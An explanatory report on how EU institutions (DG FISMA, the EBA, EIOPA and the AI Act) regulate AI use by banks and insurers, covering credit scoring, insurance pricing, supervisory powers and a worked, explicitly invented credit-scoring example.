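# DG FISMA and the European Supervisory Authorities' work on AI in finance

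## DG FISMA, the three supervisory authorities and the law on AI in finance

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the European Union use artificial intelligence (AI) to catch fraud, score loan applicants, price policies and answer customers. These uses are subject to EU financial law, most of which predates today's AI systems and rarely mentions them, and to the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a general law that sets duties according to risk. Several institutions write and apply these rules, and it is easy to confuse one institution's recommendations with requirements that another can enforce.

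The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new EU laws. The Commission's Directorate-General for Financial Stability, Financial Services and Capital Markets Union (DG FISMA) prepares financial legislation. Another department, DG CNECT, handles digital policy and includes the AI Office, which works on the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend and adopt the proposals.

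Three EU agencies, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), work out the detail of financial law. They are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The ESAs supervise individual firms in only a few cases, such as ESMA's supervision of credit rating agencies. Competent authorities supervise the rest. These are mostly national bodies, such as BaFin in Germany, but the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest euro-area banks. The ESAs try to get all these supervisors to apply the same rule in the same way, which is known as supervisory convergence.

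### What the agencies' documents can and cannot do

The ESAs work under three founding regulations from 2010 (Nos 1093/2010, 1094/2010 and 1095/2010), which share most of their wording. The strongest instrument they provide is the technical standard, which becomes binding law once the Commission adopts it. An ESA drafts a standard only where a financial law requires it to, and the Commission then has three months to decide whether to adopt it. The Commission may adopt the draft in part or with changes, but it must first discuss any changes with the ESA.

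An ESA can issue a guideline without the Commission's approval. Under Article 16 of the founding regulations, competent authorities and firms must "make every effort to comply". Each competent authority has two months to confirm whether it complies or intends to. An authority that refuses must give the ESA its reasons, and the ESA publishes the fact that the authority has refused. Nobody can fine a bank simply for departing from a guideline. But a national supervisor that has accepted the guideline will inspect the bank against it, so for the bank a guideline can differ little from a rule.

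Opinions are weaker because they carry no duty to comply or explain. Article 29 lets an ESA address them to competent authorities to build a common supervisory culture. EIOPA used an opinion for its 2025 guidance on AI in insurance. The founding regulations create no duty to comply with statements or reports either. A statement usually reminds firms of obligations that already bind them. A report sets out findings and may also describe good practice.

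The law firm Freshfields pointed out in 2024 that the ESAs had so far adopted no formal guidelines on AI. The EBA's 2020 report, ESMA's 2024 statement and EIOPA's 2025 opinion all have a lower status. They still matter, since supervisors tend to read what their own agency publishes, but a supervisor acting against a firm has to show that it breached the underlying directive or regulation.

The Commission has a seat in each agency but little voting power. Its representative attends the Board of Supervisors, which adopts guidelines and opinions, but only the heads of the national supervisors can vote there. On the smaller Management Board, the Commission votes only on the budget. DG FISMA influences the ESAs mainly by drafting the laws that give them their tasks, handling the standards they submit, and being able to ask them for advice.

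The three ESAs' work on AI began with a joint report on big data in March 2018. They concluded that the benefits of big data outweighed the risks for the time being, that existing law already dealt with many of those risks, and that new legislation would be premature. They encouraged firms to adopt good practices instead.

Four pieces of that existing law recur in everything the agencies have written on AI since. MiFID II, the directive on investment firms, requires them among other things to act in their clients' best interests and to recommend only suitable products. Solvency II regulates insurers' capital and internal governance, and the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) covers the sale of insurance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, after the 2018 report, sets rules for technology risk across finance and gives the ESAs oversight of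 the most critical technology suppliers.

### How the AI Act enters finance

Most AI in finance carries few duties under the AI Act. The heavy ones fall on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count. Point 5 of the list, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reprints, includes two from finance. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Motor insurance, investment advice and trading algorithms do not appear. (A bank that screens job applicants with AI can still come under the list's employment heading, like any other employer.)

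The boundaries are narrower than the wording might suggest. On its page of examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the Commission treats a score that supports a decision on a consumer loan or a mortgage as high-risk. The same goes for a score that a credit agency produces and passes to someone else, such as a landlord or a telephone company. But the Commission leaves out systems that do only the following:

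- sort customers for marketing
- help applicants fill in the form
- value collateral
- watch for signs of default after the bank has lent the money
- decide on margin credit, which is borrowing against securities the client already holds and which the Commission regards as a non-essential service

In insurance, systems that review life insurance applications are in scope, as are systems that predict medical costs for a risk group and turn the prediction into a premium. Claims handling is out of scope, although the Commission concedes that the result may affect what a policyholder gets from the insurance. The design of life insurance products is also out of scope, as long as the system does not assess or price individual cases.

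There is also the prior question of whether a given scoring tool is "AI". Many credit scorecards use logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In the recitals to its resolution *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), the European Parliament took the view that systems which speed up or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods" fall outside the definition. That reading is generous to lenders, but its reach is unclear, because a model that predicts default from an applicant's data does more than speed up a calculation.

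For systems that do qualify as high-risk, legislators tried to avoid making financial firms build the same controls twice. The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it. Article 17, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data handling and record-keeping. A financial institution meets most of this requirement by complying with the governance rules that already apply to it under financial law. The exceptions are the risk management system, monitoring of the product after its release, and the reporting of serious incidents.

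Similar rules apply to deployers. Under Article 26, a bank that uses a high-risk system meets its duty to monitor the system through its existing governance arrangements. It keeps the system's automatic logs with the records that financial law already requires, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations*. *Recital 158* extends the regime from banks to insurers, insurance intermediaries and other financial institutions with comparable governance duties.

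The concessions cover only organisation and paperwork. The AI Act's requirements for the system itself still apply, such as those on training data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The EBA later compared those requirements with banking law.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but on 8 July the Parliament and Council signed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The legislators said they moved the date because technical standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

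The amended text also applies the AI Act to high-risk systems already in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. This may matter more to lenders than the sixteen extra months, because a bank could keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting the high-risk duties. How long it could do so depends on what counts as a significant change. Banks recalibrate their models regularly, and it is not clear that fitting the same model to newer data would count as one.

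### The 2024 consultation

DG FISMA began collecting evidence on AI in finance before the AI Act was in force. On 18 June 2024 it published the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024), with answers due by 13 September. Its stated aims were to learn how firms use AI and to help put the AI Act and existing financial law into practice. DG FISMA said the consultation was not meant to lead to "new duplicative requirements" or to rules that might stifle innovation.

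The questionnaire had three parts. In the general part, DG FISMA asked firms whether they used AI. It also asked them to score a list of benefits and a longer list of difficulties, and to rank eight kinds of risk, from operational failure to financial instability. Another question was whether firms would start to behave alike if many of them relied on a few AI suppliers. DG FISMA also asked about general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

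The part on use cases was divided by sector into banking and payments, market infrastructure, securities markets, insurance and pensions, and asset management. Banks had to state, among other things, whether their use of AI increased or reduced discrimination, and whether they built or bought their systems. The last part covered the AI Act's application to finance.

A questionnaire of this kind collects opinions. If a bank ranks "consumer protection risk" low, DG FISMA learns what the bank thinks but little about how its customers are affected. DG FISMA invited consumer associations to reply but said that views were "particularly welcome" from firms that provide or use AI, so the design leaned towards industry.

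The accompanying workshops were also primarily for participants with concrete AI projects who were willing to share their experience and identify regulatory problems. The French markets regulator, the AMF, helped to organise them and announced online sessions with other European financial authorities for September to December 2024.

Better Finance, which represents retail investors and other users of financial services, replied on the day of the deadline. In its *Response to the European Commission's Targeted Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the group accepted that firms using AI must already comply with laws such as MiFID II, but saw a need for clarity about uses outside the high-risk category. This matters to retail investors because the high-risk list includes nothing they typically buy, such as funds or automated advice. The general part of DG FISMA's questionnaire had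 two questions on the governance of such uses, and both asked only whether firms had adopted, or planned, measures of their own. The short list helps firms worried about duplicate rules, but it leaves the protection of Better Finance's members almost entirely dependent on how supervisors apply the older law to a new technology.

DG FISMA had promised a report on the findings, "depending on the progress made". As of May 2026, the European Commission's web page for the consultation marked it as closed but listed no report on the outcome. The only documents on the page were the questionnaire and a privacy statement, both from June 2024.

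In the announcement that appears in EOC's *Commission seeks input from industry on the use of artificial intelligence*, the Commission also said that the replies would enable it to guide the financial sector on implementing the AI Act. The closest it came to such guidance was a set of draft guidelines for all sectors in May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have separate sections on credit scoring, on life and health insurance, and on the interplay with other EU legislation. The Commission issued them for comment before adopting a final version, as it explained in the companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

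These drafts help a bank work out whether its system is high-risk, but they do not explain how to use AI under MiFID II or Solvency II. This may be partly because the Commission split the work between departments. Freshfields noted at the time that DG FISMA was responsible for following up the consultation, and the AI Office in DG CNECT for drafting the AI Act guidelines.

### What the Parliament asked for

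The European Parliament addressed the gap in a resolution of 25 November 2025, which is not binding but is the fullest political statement on the subject from an EU institution. The Parliament considered existing financial legislation "mainly sufficient" for AI in its current form and warned that more legislation would add complexity and uncertainty. The ESAs had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but the Parliament was also worried that large language models can produce false output even when their training data is good.

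Its main request was that the Commission provide clear, practical guidance on how existing financial law applies to AI, in consultation with the ESAs, national supervisors and stakeholders. It also asked the Commission and national authorities to find and remove inconsistencies between the AI Act and financial law.

The Parliament also made a more specific request about DORA, which requires firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier. It asked the Commission and the ESAs to assess whether such exit plans are feasible for AI models that run on a supplier's infrastructure, especially a supplier outside the EU. This is difficult because a replacement language model behaves differently from the old one, so a bank must test everything again, whereas its files stay the same when it moves them to another data centre.

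The Parliament wanted the ESAs and national supervisors to interpret the rules consistently, apply them proportionately and improve their expertise. It asked them to watch for herd behaviour in investment advice, where firms may rely on similar models and limited data, and to weigh the value of test environments in which firms can try out AI under supervision. It also recommended that they put "tangible, operational risks" ahead of abstract or theoretical ones. That advice fits poorly with the Parliament's own emphasis on the dangers of herding and dependence on a few suppliers, because both are likely to look theoretical until they cause a loss.

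The Digital Omnibus met some of these concerns, although the Commission had proposed it on 19 November, six days before the Parliament's vote. For instance, the Parliament had asked for more clarity on the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The Parliament and the Council softened that duty for every sector, so firms now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The May 2026 draft guidelines provide some of the clarity about the AI Act that the Parliament had called for. Neither the Omnibus nor the draft guidelines provide the guidance on financial law that the Parliament put first.

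### Who would supervise a bank's AI system

The Parliament also complained about the number of supervisors, fearing that authorities with overlapping powers would read the same rules differently and so split the single market. For high-risk systems, the AI Act addresses this in Article 74(6). The national authority that supervises a financial institution also enforces the Act against it, as long as the system is directly connected with the institution's financial services. That authority can obtain the provider's documentation and training data and, if other checks have failed, the source code. According to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the legislators wanted supervisors to be able to include this work in their existing procedures.

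Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office gained exclusive power over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the European Parliament and Council made an exception for systems that financial institutions provide and that fall under Article 74(6). A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and builds a credit scorer on it therefore still answers to its financial supervisor rather than the AI Office.

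Supervision is split between two authorities when the bank buys the scorer from a technology company that built both the system and the model. The exception does not cover that company, so the AI Office supervises it as provider. The office's exclusive power does not extend to an unrelated customer, so the national authority still supervises the bank as deployer. If the bank is one of the large banks under the ECB, the ECB also has an interest, and the national authority should pass on without delay anything that might matter for the ECB's prudential work. Data protection authorities keep their own powers over the applicants' personal data.

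The type of national authority will also vary between countries, because Article 74(7) lets a member state assign the task to another authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided it ensures coordination. Two banks using the same credit-scoring system could therefore be overseen by a banking supervisor in one country and a general AI regulator in another. Article 74 gives the ESAs no power to overrule either authority, and a regulator outside finance may not be among the competent authorities to which the ESAs address their guidelines and opinions.

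## The European Banking Authority's 2020 report on big data and advanced analytics

After the joint report of March 2018, the EBA began to study how banks were using the technology in practice. Its *Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics* of January 2020 came out of the FinTech Roadmap, a programme of work on financial technology that it had also published in March 2018. "Advanced analytics" here means techniques that find patterns in large and varied data and use them to make predictions. The most important is machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

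The EBA based the report on the questionnaires that banks answer for its regular risk assessments, discussions with industry and supervisors, and published literature. The report is therefore better evidence of what banks said they were doing than of how well their systems worked. The EBA wanted to share knowledge, especially with supervisors, and did not make policy recommendations or set supervisory expectations.

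In 2019, 64% of the banks had launched tools of this kind, up from 60% in 2018. Most used fairly simple models and core banking data, such as account and repayment records. Few relied much on outside sources such as social media.

### Four pillars

The EBA grouped what a bank needs for big data and advanced analytics into four "pillars": data management, technological infrastructure, organisation and governance, and analytics methodology. Data management covers where the data come from, how good they are, and how the bank secures them and protects customers' privacy. Technological infrastructure is the computing power, storage and software that the models run on, often in a supplier's cloud. Organisation and governance covers who is responsible for a model, whether staff have the skills to question it, and whether senior managers understand it well enough to oversee it. A bank that buys a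 model from a supplier remains responsible for its use.

The fourth pillar, analytics methodology, covers how a bank builds and maintains a model. Developers collect and clean the data, choose which information the model will use, train it, and test it on cases it has not seen. The bank then puts the model into use and monitors its results. Monitoring matters more here than with ordinary software because a trained model can get worse without anyone changing it. If customers' habits or the economy change, the patterns it learned from old data may no longer hold, and the developers have to return to the earlier stages.

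### The elements of trust

The EBA also named a set of "elements of trust" that apply across the pillars, the broadest of which is ethics. It took its approach from the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI and wanted banks to consider ethical principles from the start of a project. In practice this depends mostly on governance, because someone must have the authority to stop the use of a profitable model.

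The EBA defined explainability most carefully. A model is explainable if people can follow its internal workings directly, or if the bank can give them the main factors behind a result. A traditional scorecard, which adds and subtracts points for income, debts and so on, meets the first condition. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees can meet only the second, and it needs a separate tool to estimate how much each factor contributed. The EBA considered explainability more important where a decision directly affects a customer, and it warned about models that outside suppliers sell as black boxes.

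Complex models can capture relationships that simple ones miss, such as how the same debt can be harmless at one level of income and dangerous at another. They may therefore predict better, but they are harder to understand. A bank can build both kinds of model to find out how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the simpler one, which varies from case to case.

Fairness means protecting groups against direct or indirect discrimination. Deleting ethnic origin from the data does not guarantee fairness, because a postcode may carry much of the same information. Data that represent some groups badly can also distort a model. For traceability, the bank records its data, choices and model versions so that an auditor can reconstruct how the system reached a decision.

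Data protection largely means complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Data quality needs attention throughout a model's life, because a model trained on accurate records still produces bad results when it is later given inaccurate ones.

Machine learning also creates its own security problems. Attackers can corrupt training data, design inputs that fool a model, or copy a model by querying it repeatedly. The EBA advised banks to keep up with new forms of attack. (The ECB's 2026 letter to banks concerned a different danger, attackers who use AI themselves.)

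The last element, consumer protection, includes the customer's right to complain and receive an answer in plain language, which a bank will struggle to give if it cannot explain its model.

### An illustration: one credit-scoring model

The following case and its figures are invented. A bank wants to predict which consumer loan applicants will fail to repay.

Its developers start with records of past loans, which fall under the data management pillar. They check the records for errors (data quality) and remove payments to pharmacies and clinics, which could reveal customers' health (data protection). They also notice a possible fairness problem, because the records include only people to whom the bank lent money. If loan officers used to turn away young applicants, the data contain few young borrowers, and the model may judge them badly. The bank stores the data with a cloud company (technological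 infrastructure) and limits who can change them (security).

The developers then build a simple scorecard and a complex model (analytics methodology). To compare them, they repeatedly pick one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, at random, and check which of the two each model ranks as riskier. The scorecard ranks the defaulter as riskier in 78% of pairs and the complex model in 80%. The bank decides that a gain of two percentage points justifies using a model that is harder to explain, but it drops postcodes from the model because they could stand in for ethnic origin.

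Before launch, staff who did not build the model look for flaws in it, and senior managers decide that a person must review every refusal. These steps belong to organisation and governance, and to ethics. For traceability, the bank files the approved version with its test results. A year later, interest rates rise and more borrowers default than the model predicted. The monitoring team notices, and the developers retrain the model.

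Then a customer complains that the bank refused their application. Traceability lets staff find the model version that scored the application and the data it used. The customer's predicted risk of default is 9%, compared with 4% for the average applicant. Frequent overdrafts and a short time in the current job account for the difference.

The bank divides the five points between them using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each fact's contribution over the possible orders in which the facts could enter the calculation. If the overdrafts enter first, they raise the risk from 4% to 6%, and the short job history then raises it to 9%. If the job history enters first, it raises the risk from 4% to 5%, and the overdrafts then raise it to 9%. The overdrafts therefore contribute an average of three points, and the job history an average of two.

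The bank can now tell the customer that overdrafts were the main reason for the refusal (explainability and consumer protection). But this describes only what the model did, so the bank also has to check the data. If the overdrafts belonged to another customer with the same name, the refusal would be wrong even though the explanation was accurate.

### From the report to firmer guidance

The EBA ended the report by saying that it would consider opinions or guidelines "where appropriate". Within months, part of the report's content appeared in the EBA's May 2020 guidelines on loan origination, which it had begun before the report came out. The guidelines cover automated credit decisions among many other things. They call on banks to understand the limits of the models they use, keep them traceable and auditable, and detect and prevent bias. As guidelines, they carry more weight for lenders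 than the report does.

The EBA next turned to models that determine banks' capital. With a supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own estimates of borrowers' default risk to calculate how much capital it must hold. This is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. If the estimates are too low, the bank will hold too little capital against its loans. The EBA consulted on machine learning in these models in November 2021 and published the results in *Machine learning for IRB models* in August 2023. Only 14 respondents took part, and the EBA advised caution because their experience was brief.

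Those banks used machine learning, or planned to, mainly to group borrowers by risk, and less often to estimate each group's probability of default. One respondent explained that these probabilities must be based on long-run averages, and that new kinds of data may not go back far enough. Few respondents reported using machine learning to value collateral, but supervisors in several countries believed it was more common than respondents reported. The EBA's other surveys should therefore be read with some caution too.

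The EBA based its recommendations on the pillars and elements of trust from its 2020 report, but this time it told banks what to do. On accuracy and explainability, EBA staff advised against complexity that does not significantly improve prediction. Banks should avoid inputs that add little, and should not use unstructured data, such as free text, if conventional data predict about as well. Senior managers should receive a document that explains at least the main factors behind the ratings.

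The EBA recommended testing a model on other borrowers and later periods if it performs very well on its training data. It also expected the model's parameters to stay fairly stable, since credit risk does not usually change quickly. Any update to a model used to set capital must follow existing rules on model changes. A bank needs its supervisor's approval to significantly change how the model ranks borrowers, and it may not split a large change into small ones to avoid this. A model that constantly retrains itself is therefore hard to use for setting capital, though a bank can use one to check the official model.

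Respondents also listed the tools they used to explain their models. Shapley values accounted for 40%, better documentation for 28%, graphical tools for 20% and sensitivity analysis (testing how the result changes when an input changes) for 8%. The EBA described the first figure as a share of respondents, but 40% of 14 respondents is not a whole number. The percentages are more likely shares of all the tools mentioned.

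### The comparison with the AI Act

While the AI Act was still under negotiation, the EBA (2023) called for clarifications to avoid "unintended consequences". It wanted the high-risk category to cover credit scoring for banks' loan decisions but not capital models. The legislators largely agreed. Under Recital 58 of the final Act, systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk.

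The separation is less clear in practice. Banking law requires the ratings a bank uses to calculate capital to play an essential role in its lending decisions, so that banks don't keep a separate model that understates risk just for the supervisor. If a bank has to change its lending model to comply with the AI Act, it may have to change its capital model too.

The EBA compared the AI Act with banking law and found that most of the Act's requirements matched banking law or counted as met through it. Some of the remaining requirements involved only paperwork, but human oversight and bias testing were difficult because they could change how a model works. In the EBA's view, a sound model that separates borrowers by credit risk, without statistical bias, does not in itself violate fundamental rights.

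This is a reasonable defence of credit scoring in general, since lending to people who cannot repay harms them too. It does not settle whether a lender may lawfully use a model that predicts defaults accurately for every group but relies on a fact that disadvantages one of them. That depends on whether the lender can justify using the fact. The EBA acknowledged that banking law aims to keep banks solvent and was not designed to prevent discrimination. It also expected banks to investigate non-financial inputs and to consider whether financial ones would work just as well.

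After the AI Act became law, the EBA made a fuller comparison, which it sent to the heads of DG FISMA and DG CNECT in a letter of 21 November 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025), the letter's annex compares the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those for which the Act gives banks no concession, with the matching duties in banking and payments law.

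The EBA found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules and saw no immediate need for new guidelines or changes to existing ones. However, it expected banks to need some effort to combine them. For 2026 and 2027 it planned to promote a common approach among supervisors, help them cooperate with the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and contribute to the Commission's work on implementation.

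The comparison found no contradictions, but a bank may be able to obey two laws and still have to prove the same thing twice. The comparison also covers only high-risk systems, so it offers little guidance on chatbots or fraud filters. Almost six years after the 2020 report, the EBA had issued no guidelines devoted to AI.

### How banks use AI now

Adoption has moved faster than guidance. In September 2025, the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* reported that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 2019 figure of 64%, which referred to big data and advanced analytics. A bank with a single fraud filter also counts the same as one with hundreds of models.

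Generative AI, which produces text and other content, has spread almost as widely. Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks use it, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). ECB President Christine Lagarde said in a speech on 30 September 2026 that most current uses involve limited autonomy, but AI agents are starting to take on more discretion, for instance in trading strategies.

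Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that the AI Act would still require banks to disclose their use of chatbots from August, despite the delay to its high-risk rules.

The 2020 report fits large language models less well than it fits credit scoring. The stages it describes are for a bank that trains a model on data it has chosen. A bank that buys access to a large language model usually cannot inspect the training data, and the supplier may replace the model on its own schedule. The bank can still test the answers, control which customer data it sends and decide what the system may do without a person's approval.

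According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the ECB found only a few banks that effectively applied standards for data management, the first pillar, and adapted them to AI models. The ECB plans to follow up on data quality through its existing work on how banks compile and report their risk data.

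## EIOPA's 2021 expert principles and 2025 opinion on AI in insurance

EIOPA first asked outsiders for advice, whereas the EBA wrote its 2020 report itself. In September 2019, EIOPA set up a Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics in Insurance, chaired by Esko Kivisaari, Lutz Wilhelmy and Pedro Écija Serrano. The group worked until June 2021, according to Better Finance, which contributed to it. EIOPA (2021) said it had wanted a wide range of stakeholders to identify the opportunities and risks together.

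EIOPA published the group's report as *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), with a disclaimer that the views in it did not necessarily represent EIOPA's position. The group's members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement. Insurers and supervisors did not have to follow the report.

The chairs described the ethics of insurance as a conflict between customers who want cheap cover, the pool of people who share the risk, and the insurer who manages the pool. AI intensifies this conflict because estimating each customer's risk more precisely lowers some premiums and raises others. A careful young driver may pay less, while someone with a high risk may no longer find cover.

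### The group's six principles

Under the principle of proportionality, an insurer assesses how much a particular use of AI could affect consumers and the insurer itself, then chooses a mix of controls to match. Several of the group's recommendations apply only to high-impact uses. But even when a minor tool needs little explainability, the insurer must still control its data and technology, because the law applies to every use.

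The other five principles describe the controls. On fairness and non-discrimination, the group told insurers not to base premiums on a customer's willingness to pay, or claim settlements on the lowest amount a claimant will accept. It wanted them to reduce the effect of rating factors such as credit scores. It also warned that a factor can correlate with claims without causing them.

On transparency and explainability, the group preferred models that people can understand, especially where the impact is high, and wanted insurers to tell customers the main factors that affect their premium. It accepted less detailed explanations for fraud detection, where they could help fraudsters, and put more weight on human oversight there because an insurer always has to prove fraud. For human oversight in general, the group wanted insurers to give staff documented roles and proper training, and to consider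 how AI changes their work.

The group's principle on data governance and record keeping started from the GDPR and applied the same standards to bought data as to an insurer's own. Records of high-impact models should let an auditor trace how staff built the models. The principle on robustness and performance called for models that suit their purpose, give stable results and run on systems secure against attack.

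These principles overlap with the EBA's elements of trust, partly because both drew on the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group. The insurance group was more specific about pricing, and it said that ethical use of AI takes more than obeying the law. EIOPA had less freedom when it later wrote an opinion, because it had to tie its expectations to existing legislation.

### Why EIOPA chose general guidance

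In EIOPA's review of motor and health insurance, 31% of participating firms were using AI in 2018. EIOPA reported in 2024 that half of responding non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI, and it repeated these figures in its *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). Another 30% of non-life insurers and 39% of life insurers expected to use AI within three years. The two surveys covered different lines of business, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of the increase since 2018. Most insurers developed their systems in-house and reported using mainly simpler, more explainable algorithms.

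EIOPA chose to issue general guidance first, with the option of adding detail later. It thought that if it did nothing, insurers might hold back investment for lack of clarity and national supervisors might take different approaches. It also considered detailed guidance for each use of AI, which would have dealt more thoroughly with the risks it covered. But EIOPA would have had to write that guidance in stages, leaving some uses without any for years.

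EIOPA conceded that general measures could be too vague for some uses and could let inadequately controlled systems reach customers. It expected the costs to be limited because insurers already had to comply with the underlying law, but it did not quantify them.

### Scope and the two steps

EIOPA published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* on 6 August 2025, after a consultation that ran from February to May. It issued the opinion under Article 29(1)(a) of its founding regulation and addressed it to competent authorities, so the opinion creates no duty for insurers to comply. It covers the use of AI by insurers and by intermediaries such as brokers.

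The opinion interprets Solvency II, the IDD and DORA, but only for AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk. It therefore covers motor and home insurance pricing, claims handling, fraud detection and chatbots, but not risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

The insurer's first step is to assess the impact of each AI system. EIOPA lists criteria such as the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy and the risk of discrimination. The criteria also include whether the insurance is required by law and whether people need it to take part in economic life. The insurer also assesses possible damage to its own finances, reputation and ability to keep operating. A brief assessment is enough for a system with little impact.

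In the second step, the insurer chooses controls in proportion to that impact. It can strengthen one control to make up for weakness in another. For example, nobody can fully explain how some image or text systems reach their output, so an insurer with no suitable alternative can compensate with better data governance or closer human oversight.

### What EIOPA expects

The fairness expectations are based on the duty in the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) to act in customers' best interests. Insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data and should monitor outcomes. They should also give customers a way to complain, for which an existing complaints procedure is normally enough.

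EIOPA pays particular attention to proxies, which are permitted facts that reveal a fact insurers may not use. EU law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. A motor insurer may still charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, because engine size is legitimately linked to risk. It may not set premiums by the driver's height or weight, because these would largely serve as substitutes for sex.

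Training and test data should be complete, accurate and appropriate, and records should be good enough to reproduce the model. To make results explainable, insurers can choose a simple model, or use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. They can also apply tools such as Shapley values if they document the tools' limits. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a full account of how the system works. Customers who ask should get a plain explanation of how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them.

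Human oversight begins with the board, which is responsible for the insurer's overall use of AI and needs to know enough to fulfil that role. Compliance staff, auditors, the data protection officer and actuaries each check their own area. Appointing an AI officer is optional. To keep AI systems robust, insurers should measure their performance continuously, protect them against manipulation and have a fallback in case they fail.

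An insurer that buys an AI system remains responsible for it. It should find out what data the supplier used and what the system cannot do. If the supplier withholds this information as a trade secret, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, outside audits and the insurer's own tests.

### The documentation template

EIOPA took the examples in the opinion's annex from the 2021 expert report and says they are not prescriptive. The most practical is a list of eleven kinds of record for higher-risk uses. The insurer records why it uses AI, who designed the model and how it fits into the insurer's computer systems. It describes how staff collected, prepared and later improved the data, and why they chose one algorithm over others. It also records how it measures performance, how it protects the model from attack, and what its impact assessment found.

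The insurer keeps the code of every model it puts into use. For high-impact models, it also keeps the training data and settings, including the random seeds, the starting numbers needed to repeat the training exactly. If this is too burdensome, it may use other methods that still allow an audit. The pricing blog Burning Cost (2026) called the template the closest any regulator had come to a worked example for non-life pricing models. It expected the opinion to also reach some British pricing teams through the common standards of EU insurance groups.

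The annex also contains five measures of fairness, some of which conflict. "Demographic parity" requires that each group receive favourable outcomes at the same rate, while "individual fairness" requires that people with the same risk pay the same premium. If one group has more accidents on average, an insurer that prices by risk will fail to meet demographic parity. EIOPA acknowledged the problem but left the choice of measure to insurers, so two insurers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

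### A motor model and a health model

Suppose a motor insurer and a private health insurer each build a pricing model that combines hundreds of decision trees. The motor insurer follows the opinion, and its impact assessment should come out fairly high because the model affects many people who must buy cover by law. The health insurer comes under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Because it built the model for its own use, it has the duties of both provider and deployer.

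| | Motor insurer | Health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Solvency II, IDD and DORA, as EIOPA interprets them | The AI Act, alongside the same insurance laws |
| Before launch | Assess the model's impact and choose matching controls | Check the model against the AI Act's requirements, register it in an EU database and assess its effect on fundamental rights |
| Bias | Make reasonable efforts to remove it | Examine the data for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce it |
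| Records | Keep enough to reproduce the model; the template is optional | Keep technical documentation with prescribed contents, and automatic logs |
| Human oversight | Match it to the model's impact | Design the model so that people can oversee it, and assign competent staff |
| Customers | Explain the model's influence on request | Tell applicants about the system, and explain its role in a decision on request |
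| Start date | Existing insurance law applies now | AI Act duties apply from 2 December 2027 |

The controls have much in common, but the motor insurer has far more scope than the health insurer to argue that a particular measure would be disproportionate. The health insurer would have fewer duties if it bought the model, because the seller would then be the provider. Focus Team Assicurazioni's *EIOPA* (2026), an Italian law firm's briefing, also describes the duties as heavier for insurers that develop their own systems.

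The GDPR makes it harder for insurers to test for bias because it restricts the collection of data such as customers' ethnic origin. Without that data, an insurer cannot easily check whether its prices disadvantage an ethnic group. The Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for some processing of such data, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The division runs through individual companies too. If the health insurer also uses AI to handle claims, that system falls under EIOPA's opinion.

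### Does the opinion create new duties?

EIOPA's stakeholder group for insurance reported "intense debate" among its members about the draft (IRSG, 2025). The strongest criticism from industry came from Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations. In its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025), it doubted EIOPA's assurance that it was adding no requirements and not extending the AI Act to other systems. The draft repeatedly said what insurers "should" do, and supervisors might treat these expectations as obligations. Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to delete anything that existing law did not explicitly cover, or to label it as a suggestion.

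It also complained that insurers often cannot get the training data of a system they buy, and that the draft demanded data sets "free of bias" when none entirely is. It added that some countries planned to put their data protection authority in charge of the AI Act, so an insurer could answer to one authority for its high-risk systems and to another for the rest.

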